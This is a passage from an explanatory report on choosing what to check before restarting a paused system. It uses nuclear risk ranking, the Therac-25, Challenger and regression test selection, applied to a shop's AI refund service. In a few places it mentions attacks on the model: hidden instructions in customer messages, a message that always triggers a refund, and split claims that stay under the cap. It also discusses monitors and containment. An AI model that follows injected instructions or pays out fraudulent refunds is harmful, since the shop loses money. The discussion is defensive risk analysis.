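Corrective action, the process by which staff report and fix faults, was not among them. It had 11 errors in 649 checks, or 1.7%. Yet NRC and FirstEnergy had both concluded that failures in corrective action had contributed significantly to the damage to the reactor vessel. The inspectors reasonably questioned how far the method's other negative results could be trusted.

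Managers had told the review teams not to record more examples of problems already known to be widespread, unless an example was important to safety. The teams had also looked only at corrective actions for equipment in the systems under review. The inspectors accepted this explanation, but it meant that the count was lowest where the company already had the most reason for concern. The pump problem was omitted because of a similar habit of leaving known faults off a new list. Anyone who combines such lists to make a restart decision has to add the known faults back.

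A second inspection was less favourable about the company's searches. An NRC team spent ten months reviewing how FirstEnergy had handled several hundred problems (NRC, 2004). It found weaknesses in how the company worked out the nature and extent of faults, particularly in the design of safety systems, and in the quality of its engineering calculations. Each finding was of very low safety significance, and the oversight panel judged the corrective action programme acceptable for restart.

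The panel recommended restart in February 2004. In its slides for senior managers, included in a briefing book from NRC (2004), it listed the high pressure injection pumps under one of its most challenging areas. It also proposed an order requiring independent outside assessments of the plant's safety culture, engineering, corrective action and operations. The panel evidently did not think the system reviews alone could support the decision.

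### Whether the method works for software and AI

A PRA can rank a system properly only if the analysts have included the accidents in which it matters. Suppose they overlooked a fourth system, D, in the example with A, B and C, and that D fails with a probability of 0.001 and causes harm by itself. The true total is then about 0.002, and D accounts for half of it. But in the analysts' model, D has an FV of 0 and a RAW of 1, the same values as a system that does nothing for safety.

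Nuclear guidelines allow for systems that a plant's probabilistic risk assessment leaves out. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's procedure, such a system starts as a candidate for low significance, but engineers must still consider what it adds to the plant's layers of protection and present their case to a review panel. Analysts can also draw on decades of reactor accidents and breakdowns.

For a small program with a fixed job, such as opening a valve at a set pressure, an analyst could probably write a fairly complete list of failures. This is much harder for a model that reads free text and uses tools. In the shop's refund service, an obvious accident is that the model approves an excessive refund and the permission service fails to block it. But a customer could also split one false claim into ten small ones, each below the cap, or hide instructions in a message that the model then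 follows. An analyst who had not thought of these attacks would give systems no credit for guarding against them.

The method also needs usable probabilities, which even nuclear engineers have trouble producing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter regulation, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, but a later recalculation put it at twice as likely. The group also argued that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than estimated in the risk studies. The group may have picked striking cases, but a correction from 13 to 2 is large enough to change a ranking.

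FV is more sensitive than RAW to errors in a system's own failure rate. If C fails ten times as often as the analysts thought, its FV rises from 1% to 9%, while its RAW falls only from 990 to about 910. When nobody knows how often a system fails, RAW is the more reliable basis for a ranking because it assumes the system has failed.

For a new AI model, the failure rate usually has to be estimated from tests. If a model passes n independent tests without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. The shop reran 500 old refund cases and no answers changed, so the rate of changed answers on cases like those is probably below 0.6%. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 clean cases, and they would have to resemble the cases that arrive after the restart.

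People can also deliberately look for a model's failures. If one customer finds a message that reliably produces a refund, he can send it again and tell others. The average error rate in testing is then a poor predictor of next week's rate. RAW assumes certain failure, which seems extreme for a pump but may be close to the truth for a model under attack.

The example with A and B also assumed that their failures were independent, because it multiplied their probabilities. Suppose A is the refund model, which makes a serious error in 2% of cases, and B is a second model, which misses 5% of those errors. Serious errors then go uncaught in 0.1% of cases. But if B is a copy of A, it will tend to miss A's mistakes. If it misses 80% of them, the rate rises to 1.6%, which is 16 times as high. Nuclear analysts face a similar problem with identical pumps, which can fail together, and NEI tells them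 to consider adding a common-cause failure wherever their risk model lacks one. They have records of such failures, whereas the shop would have to measure how often its two models make the same mistake.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems. Assessors identify hazards by sampling from the possible ones, a method called aspect-oriented hazard analysis. They then model risk pathways, tracing causes and effects forwards and backwards to estimate the size of each risk. The framework includes tools for handling uncertain estimates, guidance on recording the reasoning behind them, and a workbook for the whole assessment.

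Sampling hazards is practical because nobody can list them all, but it makes FV hard to interpret. FV is a share of total risk, and assessors who have only sampled the hazards do not know the total. RAW has the same weakness because it also divides by R. A restart team could instead compare the absolute increase in risk, R₁ − R, for each part of the system. This increase stays almost the same if the assessors have missed a hazard unrelated to that part.

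The recorded reasoning may be the most useful part of a risk estimate after a pause. If an assessor wrote that a certain misuse was unlikely because only staff could reach the service, and the service has since opened to customers, the next team can see which estimate to discard. This helps even if the original number was little more than a guess.

### Ranking without reliable probabilities

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted rankings that leave out how often components fail. Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) do not easily capture pipes and tanks, which have no moving parts and rarely break. In a review of methods for classifying such components, NRC staff noted that the methods they had already approved were based only on the consequences of failure. An analyst assumes that a pipe has broken and estimates the chance that core damage follows. If that chance is above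 1 in 10,000, the pipe counts as safety-significant, however unlikely the break.

EPRI proposed a method that also accounts for how often pipes break. The staff observed that this method could give a low rank to a pipe whose failure would certainly damage the core, if the pipe was likely to break only once in 100 million years. This is the same disagreement as over C. Good data on pipe breaks would make EPRI's approach easier to defend, but a software team with no comparable data is better off with the older approach.

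The team can make a rough version of the ranking without any probabilities. It assumes that each part has failed in the worst plausible way and asks what would still prevent or limit the harm. Applied to the refund service, the result might look like this:

| Part | Worst plausible failure | What still limits the loss | Check before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission service | It pays whatever the model approves | Nothing, until somebody reads the accounts | Submit refunds above the cap and confirm that it blocks them |
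| Model | It approves claims that it should refuse | The cap on each refund | Run recent cases, including electrical goods |
| Returns policy data | The model applies old rules to every customer | The cap on each refund | Compare the stored copy with the current policy |
| Library that formats emails | Customers receive unreadable messages | No money moves | Send one message and read it |

The weakness of this method is that it ignores how often each part fails. In the example with A, B and C, it would rank C first because C has no backup, although A and B together cause 99% of the risk. It also tends to produce a long list, since it's possible to imagine a disaster for almost any part. The shop can shorten the list by looking first at high-ranking parts that changed or went unused during the pause. It should still briefly check the others, since its records may not show a vendor's change.

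For the shop's 52 changed libraries, this suggests spending a day on the one that calculates refund amounts and a minute on the one that formats emails. But in many programs, a library has all the permissions of the program that loads it. If the email library can also reach the payment system, a faulty or malicious update to it could do as much damage as a fault in the permission service, so a minute would be far too short.

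## Asking what each system does for safety

A restart team can also list the functions that keep people safe, such as removing heat from the fuel, and then identify every system that performs one or could interfere with it. This doesn't require failure rates, which helps after a long stop, when the old rates may no longer be accurate.

Two US nuclear rules select equipment roughly this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote both for plants in normal operation, but a restart team can use most of their logic.

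### Equipment outside the safety systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Maintenance Rule (section 50.65 of its regulations) requires nuclear plant owners to monitor whether their maintenance is working. The rule covers all "safety-related" equipment, which the regulations define by three functions: keeping the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, and preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people outside the plant to radiation (eCFR).

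The rule also covers equipment without that status if it meets any one of three tests, which NRC (1997) summarised. The table pairs each test with invented examples from a nuclear plant and the shop's refund service.

| Equipment is in scope if | Plant example | Refund service example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rely on it to limit an accident or disturbance, or use it in emergency procedures | A fire pump that can refill a cooling tank | The payment report that staff would use to trace wrong refunds |
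| Its failure could stop safety-related equipment from doing its job | A floor drain in a pump room | The server from which the permission service reads the cap |
| Its failure could cause an emergency shutdown or set off safety equipment | A water pump in the turbine hall | A wrong clock that makes valid certificates look expired |

The drain has no safety function of its own, so a reviewer working from a list of safety equipment would miss it. She would find it only by asking what could disable the pumps. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy similarly worried that a pipe might break and flood a pump room.

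The turbine-hall pump is in scope because its failure can cause an emergency shutdown, and the safety equipment could fail each time a shutdown requires it. According to NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness*, one aim of the rule is to minimise such shutdowns. Suppose the safety equipment fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the plant needs it once a year, it fails about 0.001 times a year. If a neglected pump raises that to five uses a year, it fails about 0.005 times a year, even though the equipment itself has not changed.

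The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* praises the rule's breadth because it protects owners from focusing on the latest problem while the next one grows unnoticed. A restart team is especially prone to this mistake because everyone on it knows what caused the stop.

### Legal status and safety significance

The Maintenance Rule's tests determine whether an item belongs on the list, but a team also has to decide how thoroughly to check it. NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) created a voluntary rule, section 50.69, that helps with this decision. Owners who adopt it sort equipment by its legal status and by whether it performs a "safety significant function".

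eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* defines a function as safety significant if its loss or deterioration could have a "significant adverse effect on defense-in-depth, safety margin, or risk". Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to harm. Safety margin is the gap between what equipment can withstand and what it is likely to face. A function can therefore be safety significant even if it adds almost nothing to total risk.

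| | Safety-significant function | Only functions of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1: the existing requirements stay | RISC-3: the owner may drop many special requirements |
| **Not safety-related** | RISC-2: the owner must confirm that its upkeep supports the performance assumed in the sorting | RISC-4: the owner may treat it much like ordinary industrial equipment |

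A backup generator that an owner bought years after the plant opened may prevent many accidents even though it isn't classified as safety-related, while some valves that are classified that way do little to prevent them. A team that checks only the safety-related list will miss the generator and spend days on the valves.

For a safety-related item of low significance, the owner can drop NRC's special quality assurance programme, the required proof that electrical equipment survives accident conditions, and most of the Maintenance Rule. The owner must still have reasonable confidence that the item will work in the conditions its designers planned for, including earthquakes, and must test it periodically. NRC tells its inspectors that the sorting does not let an owner eliminate the item's required functions. By the same logic, a low category would justify a lighter check before restart, but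 not skipping the item.

A low category can also permit changes that invalidate it. NRC staff noted that EPRI's proposed method for ranking pipes would have let owners repair some low-ranked pipes with materials whose chance of failure was unknown. The low rank depended on the pipes rarely breaking, and these repairs might have made breaks more likely.

Owners must guard against this by comparing test results with the failure rates they assumed, and must review the sorting at least once every two refuelling outages. An idle plant produces fewer test results, and its refuelling schedule has stopped, so a restart team should probably treat an old category as provisional until someone has compared it with the plant's current condition.

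The rule also requires owners to sort whole systems, not just selected parts. NRC explains that this ensures the owner identifies all of a system's safety functions before judging any component. For example, a valve might have to open in one accident to let cooling water in, and stay shut in another to keep radioactive water from getting out. An engineer who looked only at the cooling function could call the valve unimportant because another pipe also supplies water.

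### The expert panel

A panel of experts decides how to sort the items. The panel must consider the results of a risk model, but it can treat an item as significant even when the model's numbers for it are low. Between them, the panel's members must know risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and the individual systems.

One reason to allow this is that the rule requires the model to cover only accidents that start inside the plant at full power. The sorting as a whole must also address earthquakes, shutdowns and anything else the model leaves out. This matters a great deal at a restart, because the plant goes through cold, heating and low-power stages before it reaches full power.

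It is harder to know whether two panels would reach the same answer. At a meeting on the planned rule, NRC and industry representatives discussed using pilot projects to test whether panels were reasonably consistent and predictable. If they were, the rule could be less prescriptive and NRC could review less of their work. National Law Review reported that NRC also questioned whether the engineering questions put to panels were clear and rigorous enough. The industry promised written procedures and invited NRC to sit in on meetings.

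Watching a panel meet shows how seriously its members take the job, but not whether a different panel would agree with them. Giving two panels the same ten systems and comparing their answers would be a better test, and an inexpensive one. Letting any member add a system freely but requiring a written reason to remove one would also help. At Davis-Besse, a panel of senior engineers knew about the trouble with the high pressure injection pumps and still left it out of the project.

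### Operable and functional

In US reactor licences, an item is "operable" if it can perform its specified safety function and if the power, cooling, controls and lubrication it needs can also perform their supporting functions. A pump that starts when someone presses the button may still not be operable. NRC guidance has used "functional" for equipment that the licence's operating limits don't cover but that can do the job set out in the plant's approved documents. Engineers also use "functional" more loosely for a machine that currently works.

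In the loose sense, a pump can be functional without being operable. It might deliver full flow in every test while its earthquake support is missing a bolt. The Davis-Besse injection pumps could presumably move clean water, but after a large pipe break they would have had to move water full of debris. A test record should therefore give the test conditions as well as the result.

Checking operability also means checking support systems. If one cooling loop serves three pumps, its failure can make all three inoperable, and a reviewer who tests only the pumps may not find the cause.

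*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026), a conference paper on AI in safety-critical industries, treats operability as a requirement that a system either meets or fails. For example, a requirement might set the temperature reading at which the software must switch on the ventilation. The paper treats functionality as the probability that the system completes its task, which a tester can estimate separately for each range of inputs.

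Valiaveedu suggests using a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Suppose the shop's 500 refund cases include 400 claims below $20, 80 between $20 and $60, and 20 above $60, and that the model gets them all right. If the tester starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, the estimated rate after n correct answers is

1 / (n + 2)

That gives about 0.25% for the cheapest claims, 1.2% for the middle range and 4.5% for the most expensive. The shop has tested least where a mistake costs most, even though the overall result looks good. Sorting the cases this way takes only a few minutes and shows where the next hundred tests should go.

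The two sets of definitions don't match. An engineer who tells a nuclear inspector that an AI system is "functional" may mean only that it usually works, but the inspector needs to know much more than that.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how it gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. If the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive many times the intended dose.

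AECL's older Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, devices that stop the beam when the machine is in an unsafe state, whatever the software does. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, reusing some routines from earlier machines. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that one of the Therac-25's software errors also existed in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but harmed nobody.

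A line-by-line comparison of the reused routines would have revealed little to worry about, because the code did not show that they had gone from being one layer of protection to being the main one. A review by function would at least have led reviewers to ask what now stopped the beam. The Ariane 501 rocket had a related problem with software from its predecessor.

AECL's first safety analysis left out the software. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure or find anything wrong with the switch. It then claimed that its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner found this hard to justify and suspected that AECL had multiplied the failure rates of the parts it had considered. Such a calculation can be arithmetically correct without accounting for the software.

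In 1986, after two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and ordered a corrective action plan. As a temporary fix, AECL told hospitals to remove some keys from the keyboard. The FDA wanted a more specific warning, and the two sides exchanged information about the plan for months, according to the Online Ethics Center. In January 1987, the machine was still in use and overdosed another patient in Yakima, Washington. A different software defect caused this overdose, so fixing only the Tyler defect could not have prevented it.

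On 10 February, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the company had completed a broader plan. Canada's regulator did much the same. The recommendation was to last until August, and the plan kept growing in the meantime.

| Date in 1987 | What prompted the change | What the FDA, users or AECL wanted to add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The Yakima overdose | A hardware interlock for the turntable and corrections to three software problems |
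| March | A meeting of users, regulators and AECL | A ranked list of modifications, independent evaluation of the software, and a printed record of what the machine did |
| 9 April | The FDA's reading of Revision 3 | Corrected circuit descriptions and answers about the turntable sensor and an editing key |
| 26 May | The FDA's conditional approval of Revision 4 | Final test results, an independent safety analysis and a revised manual for customers |
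| 5 June | The new safety analysis | Electron-beam scanning, energy selection, beam shutoff, and calibration or steering |
| 21 July | Revision 5, the final plan | The results of the tests and analysis, with three hardware changes that users had requested |

According to an internal FDA memo from February, the proposed plan could reasonably be expected to correct the faults it addressed, but the FDA could not say it was confident in the whole system. Four months later, the safety analysis found four potentially hazardous subsystems that Revision 4 had missed. One was beam shutoff, which would surely be near the top of any list of safety functions for a machine that had been giving overdoses. AECL reached it last because it had started from known faults.

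There was also reason to doubt how thorough the checks were. An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data appeared to prove the opposite of what the company claimed. AECL's quality assurance manager later said that he had seen the machine work properly himself and that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The company agreed to repeat the test. The manager had told users at the March meeting that AECL had tested its changes but not documented the tests.

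In Revision 5, AECL still postponed some checks on data that the machine loaded from tape, and it expected the software documentation to take more than a year. The FDA therefore had no complete description to check the software against, which helps explain its interest in hardware. One hardware addition was a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and cut the beam after a single pulse, whatever had gone wrong in the software. An official could test that circuit without understanding the program.

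Ed Miller, the head of standards enforcement at the FDA's device centre, wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every software problem, but he was confident that the Therac-25's new hardware and software features would prevent catastrophic results. Relying on such features is a sensible basis for a restart, provided the backup is independent. Looking back three decades later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. She acknowledged in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 record has gaps, because nobody officially investigated the accidents and little is known about how AECL developed the program.

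### When every item is critical

The main objection to choosing by function is that too many items turn out to be vital. NASA had this problem with the Space Shuttle. Its engineers classified parts by the worst consequence of failure, and the top categories held parts that could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the US National Research Council audited the method in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988).

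The audit found that NASA treated the thousands of items in these top categories alike, even though some were far more likely to fail than others. At an hour each, 1,000 items would take one engineer 25 weeks, and the list didn't indicate where to start. The auditors wanted NASA to consider the likelihood of failure and set priorities.

The booster joint that failed on Challenger had been in NASA's top category for worst consequences of failure since 1982. The classification was correct, but managers did not act on it and the launch went ahead. This is strong evidence against relying on worst consequences alone.

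AECL made the opposite mistake by trusting a number that left out the software. A reasonable compromise is to build the list from functions and then order it by likelihood. Where a good PRA exists, FV and RAW can help. Elsewhere, as with the refund service, a team can start with critical items that changed or went unused during the pause. In either case, the team should be much more reluctant to remove a critical item than to move it down the list.

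### Matching the test to the use

The FDA has since applied a graded approach to software in factories that make medical devices. It issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* in September 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*. Both are guidance, so manufacturers may use another method if it satisfies the law.

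Under the 2026 version, a manufacturer first identifies what it will use the software for. It then considers how a failure could affect the safety or quality of the device, and does only the testing that this risk requires. A program that rejects faulty pacemakers on an assembly line would need far more testing than one that records who attended a training course. Manufacturers can combine planned tests with unscripted ones, in which testers explore the software freely, and can draw on a supplier's validation work. The approach also covers AI tools and cloud services.

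Under the guidance, a manufacturer has to maintain validation throughout the software's life, so one that restarts production after six months can compare how it uses the software now with the use it validated. The shop's refund service would fail that comparison because it now handles electrical goods, even though nobody changed its code.

A system's intended use can be misleading because its actual use may differ. A factory might buy a program to plan deliveries, and staff might later use it to decide which batches to release. The risk assessment would still describe a harmless scheduling tool. A reviewer should therefore ask users what they do with the software, as well as read the purchase documents.

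The guidance also does not cover software that is itself a medical device or part of one, so it would not apply to the program that ran the Therac-25.

### Safety functions for AI without a design basis

AI services have no standard list of safety functions, but four groups cover most of what a restart team needs. Prevention functions stop harmful actions, detection functions identify them, limitation functions reduce the damage, and support functions keep the other three groups working.

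| Function | Refund service | AI training run with tool use | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The permission service blocks refunds above the cap | Network rules keep the model's tools away from outside systems | The protection blocks every forbidden action in a test set |
| Detection | Staff or a program spot unusual refunds | A monitor reads the model's actions and alerts staff | It catches an agreed share of planted cases within a set time |
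| Limitation | Staff can freeze payments | Staff can stop the workload and withdraw its access | They finish within a set time |
| Support | Certificates, logs and clocks work | Logs, identity checks and on-call staff are available | If one fails, the service stops or staff find out |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. In a nuclear plant, the requirements come from the design basis, which sets out what equipment must do and within what limits. Engineers choose a set of accidents, work out what the equipment would have to do in each, and design it accordingly. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would add a formal definition of these "design basis events". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC considers choosing these events a critical step because they determine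 which equipment needs stricter treatment and what it must be able to do.

An AI model's developer trains it on examples and then measures what it can do, rather than deriving its behaviour from a list of accidents. A reviewer can compare the model's answers before and after a pause, but this shows only whether its behaviour has changed. If it was approving bad refunds before the pause, it will pass the test by continuing to approve them. Leveson and Turner observed that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions, rather than in the code. A missing requirement is therefore a poor reason to rely only on a before-and-after comparison.

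The shop can write a small design basis of its own. Suppose it chooses one event, in which an attacker finds a message that always produces a refund. The service can pay 60 refunds an hour, and the cap is $100, so the attacker can take up to $6,000 an hour. The greatest loss is

loss = hourly loss × (time to detect + time to stop)

If staff need two hours to notice a problem and another half hour to freeze payments, the shop could lose $15,000. If the shop is willing to lose only $5,000, staff must notice the problem and freeze payments within 50 minutes. The team can test this with a drill before restart, without understanding how the model works.

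The calculation depends on the cap. If a vendor's update has removed it, 50 minutes may be far too slow, so the team should test the permission service before it relies on the drill. The shop also has to choose more than one event. A flood of small false claims, a hidden instruction in a customer's message and an outage of the logs would place different demands on the service. An attacker may still try something that isn't on the list, and a list that looks complete can make people less watchful.

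Detection needs particular care because a system can miss a hazard, misclassify it, or recognise it but fail to send the alert, as Valiaveedu notes. In one of the paper's examples, a ship's system mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up. A test that only counts how many planted cases a monitor recognises would miss a broken alert, so the test should also check that the alert reaches the person who has to act.

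Valiaveedu also recommends "Guardian Angels", simpler rule-based systems that take over when the risk rises. The Therac-25's single-pulse circuit did something similar. A rule-based system can have an exact requirement, such as never paying more than $100, even when the model has none. The paper reports no trial of this design, but the reasoning is sound for harms that a simple rule can detect.

Many harms are harder to put into a rule. A fixed limit won't help a shop work out whether a customer is lying about a broken kettle, or a doctor work out whether plausible advice is wrong for one patient. For these tasks, the reviewers need people who know the work to decide what counts as a correct answer and how many wrong ones to accept. Valiaveedu adds ten attributes to check, including whether the data covers rare events and whether the model has established limits, but sets no pass mark for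 any of them. The people responsible for the restart have to do that, preferably before they see the test results.

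## Finding the edge of a software system

On a power plant's drawings, a system's boundary often falls at a valve or a circuit breaker. The boundary is therefore partly physical, because water can't cross a closed valve.

Software teams draw diagrams too, but the diagrams tend to go out of date, and the lines on them don't stop data from crossing. The shop's refund service shares code libraries with other programs, takes its settings from a shared server, and writes to a database that the accounts department reads. A boundary around the refund program alone leaves out most of what could go wrong with it, while a boundary around everything it touches includes the payment company and half of the shop's other software. The team has to draw the line somewhere in between, so it needs to know how the parts connect.

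### Following the links from a change

Software engineers usually start with change-impact analysis, which has four steps:

1. List everything that changed, including code, library versions, settings, data formats and outside services.
2. Find whatever relies directly on an item on the list, and add it.
3. Repeat the search for each new item until it turns up nothing more. The full list is now the dependency closure.
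4. Pick the tests that touch anything in the closure.

If S₀ is the set of changes and D(S) is everything that relies directly on a member of S, each round of the search gives

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ D(Sₙ)

and the search ends when a round adds nothing.

Suppose the shop's refund service and invoicing service both load a library that handles amounts of money. The refund service records each refund in a database table, and a monitoring program reads the table and alerts staff to unusually large refunds. During the pause, the shop installs a new version of the library that stores amounts in dollars instead of cents.

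A map of code links from L reaches P and Q but not R, because R neither loads L nor calls P. The tests of L, P and Q may all pass, since all three now use dollars. But R still treats amounts as cents, so it reads a $90 refund as 90 cents and raises no alert. To find R, the team needs a data-flow record that shows which programs write to the table and which read it.

Database logs can supply that record, but only for programs that ran while logging was on. A report that runs once a year will be missing from most months' logs, and logs from the pause itself may be empty. The team should therefore use logs from before the pause, going back as far as possible.

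Even code links are hard to map. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a comparison of 50 Python projects. A leading tool that maps links by reading the code crashed, timed out or ran out of memory on 11 of them. On the other 39, it found only 49% of the links that another tool observed while the programs were running. One reason is that a name in a Python program may not be tied to a specific function until the program runs.

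Wang and colleagues built a tool that initially links a test to every function it might use, so if a test uses the name "total" and four functions have that name, the tool links the test to all four. It then removes links that the context rules out, along with some that the test has never used in earlier runs. On 500 code changes from ten projects, the tool selected every affected test for 99.6% of the changes and skipped about 70% of the test files. An existing tool that follows links between whole files did so for only 76.6% of the changes.

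The researchers also adapted a more cautious file-level method for comparison. They reported that it could skip only about 7% of the test files, because loading one Python file often loads many others. A coarse map can therefore put nearly everything in the closure, leaving the team little to skip.

For the 99.6% figure, Wang and colleagues counted a test as affected only if it ran the changed code. This also limits how well the figure applies to the shop, where a test of R would not count because R only reads what P wrote.

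Settings are easy to miss too. Some teams use a coverage map, which records the code that each test runs, and rerun a test whenever that code changes. Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues (*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration*, 2025) note that this approach typically misses changes to configuration files. It would also have missed the changed default that removed the shop's refund cap, because a vendor made that change.

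### When it is safe to skip a test

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Regression test selection means choosing only some of those tests to rerun. *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) calls a selection method "safe" if it picks every existing test that can expose a fault in the changed program. A safe method can still miss a fault that no existing test can expose.

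A method that picks only the tests affected by changed code is safe under three assumptions:

- The old program passed every test.
- The team can tell which tests are obsolete because the program is now supposed to do something different.
- Nothing that could affect the result has changed except the code.

If these all hold, a test that runs no changed or deleted code must give the same output as before. The old output was correct, and the correct answer hasn't changed, so the test cannot fail and the team can skip it.

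Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, gave an algorithm for choosing which tests to rerun after a change. It compares the old and new versions along each route through the program and, where they differ, selects the tests that took that route in earlier runs. Their example is a small program that averages the numbers in a file, with three tests that use an empty file, a file containing −1 that should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer edited only the error step, the algorithm would select the test with −1 and skip the other two.

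A pause can break all of the assumptions. The shop may have stopped the service because it was already giving wrong answers. The shop now sells electrical goods, so some of the old expected answers may be wrong, and someone has to identify them. The assumption about surroundings is the most likely to fail, since certificates expire and vendors change their defaults. Rothermel and Harrold give the example of moving a program to a computer with less memory, where a test can fail even if it runs no changed code.

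If nobody has edited the code during a year's pause, a safe test-selection method selects no tests. The method is working as designed, but an empty selection is a very poor basis for a restart. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) reports that experiments on regression testing commonly assume the software's surroundings stay constant. Their results are therefore probably better than a restart team should expect.

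Rothermel and Harrold knew that the assumption often fails, and suggested looking for ways to control the environment before abandoning the assumption. The shop could run its whole test suite in the current environment, then rerun any failures in a stored copy of the old environment. A test that fails only in the current environment points to a change outside the code. Rothermel and Harrold guessed that if there isn't time for the whole suite, tests of changed code are still the better ones to run. That seems right, as long as nobody calls the result safe.

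### Predicting which tests will fail

Large companies often have too many tests to run after every change and too many links to map. In 2018, engineers at Facebook described a system that learned from past test results which tests a change was likely to break. It halved the computing cost of testing changes while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

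The two percentages differ because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. Suppose the system catches each failure with a probability of 95% and a change breaks three tests. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But a fault that only one test can detect has a 1 in 20 chance of going undetected. Many safety functions have only one good test, so a restart team should run those tests whatever the prediction.

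Newer systems run fewer tests. Plyusnin and colleagues describe one at T-Technologies, a Russian company with more than 40,000 code repositories. It chooses tests using the history of each changed file and how close the file is to the test in the folder structure. It selects 15% of the tests and detects over 95% of failures. An earlier tool based on coverage maps typically selected 40–50% of the tests on one of the company's main projects.

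These systems need a history of failures, which can be lost during a pause. Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, note that some projects keep test results for only one or two weeks, so a project paused for a month could have none left. The history can also mislead, because many failures come from "flaky" tests, which pass or fail unpredictably. More than 90% of the 1,065 test failures the researchers examined in JabRef, an open-source program, were flaky.

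Jungwirth and colleagues instead trained their system on which tests and code developers had edited together. They tried it on three large projects, from BMW, Teamscale and GitLab, and it put failing tests early in the run nearly as well as a system trained on failures. This approach doesn't need the missing failure history, but it may not help with R, because if a different team maintains R, that team may never have edited R's tests together with L.

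All these systems also learn from ordinary working days, when a developer changes a few files. A restart after a year can bring dozens of new library versions at once, which is probably unlike anything in the training data. In daily work, a company can run the full suite overnight and catch whatever the predictions missed, but after a restart, the service may have paid out a lot of money by morning. The predictions are useful for deciding which tests to run first, but the team should be cautious about using them to drop tests.

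### Why selection weakens for AI models

Test selection saves time because most of an ordinary program is unaffected by any given change. A model's weights can't be divided so clearly into affected and unaffected parts. Researchers can sometimes connect parts of a model to particular topics, but not reliably enough to establish that retraining it on kettles hasn't changed its answers about shoes. Since new weights could alter any answer, the dependency closure contains every test that uses the model, and tracing dependencies no longer narrows the choice of tests. A new prompt has much the same effect, since the model processes it along with every message.

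Even a large test set checks only a sample of the model's behaviour, because customers can phrase a request in endless ways.

The team then has to decide what to sample. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of models that work with code, addresses this choice for a tester who can do only a fixed amount of inspection. The tester can score each input by how uncertain the model is about its answer, or by how unusual the model's internal state is, and use the scores to choose which answers to inspect.

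Testing hard inputs helps find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they happen, because the inputs aren't a random sample. The shop could draw 300 of its 500 test cases at random to estimate the error rate, and choose the other 200 because they are expensive, unusual or uncertain. It should report the two results separately.

Link-following still works for the ordinary software around the model. The shop can trace changes in the permission service or the refund table, and needs sampling only for the model's own answers.

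### What happens when a model is updated

An update can improve a model's average score and still break answers that used to be right. Suppose the old model gets 450 of the shop's 500 cases right and the new one gets 460. The update might have fixed 10 answers and broken none, or fixed 40 and broken 30. The average is the same either way, but if 30 answers broke, somebody should read them before the restart.

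Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured how often this happens. They asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage of text answers a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the models' grades with human ones on two datasets, from 2019 and 2020. These are some of their results with the simpler of two prompting methods:

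| Update | Accuracy before (2019, 2020) | Accuracy after (2019, 2020) | Cases that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 45%, 52% | 47%, 51% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 47%, 59% | 54%, 62% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23%, 24% | 36%, 41% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 58%, 59% | 43%, 49% | 22.6% |
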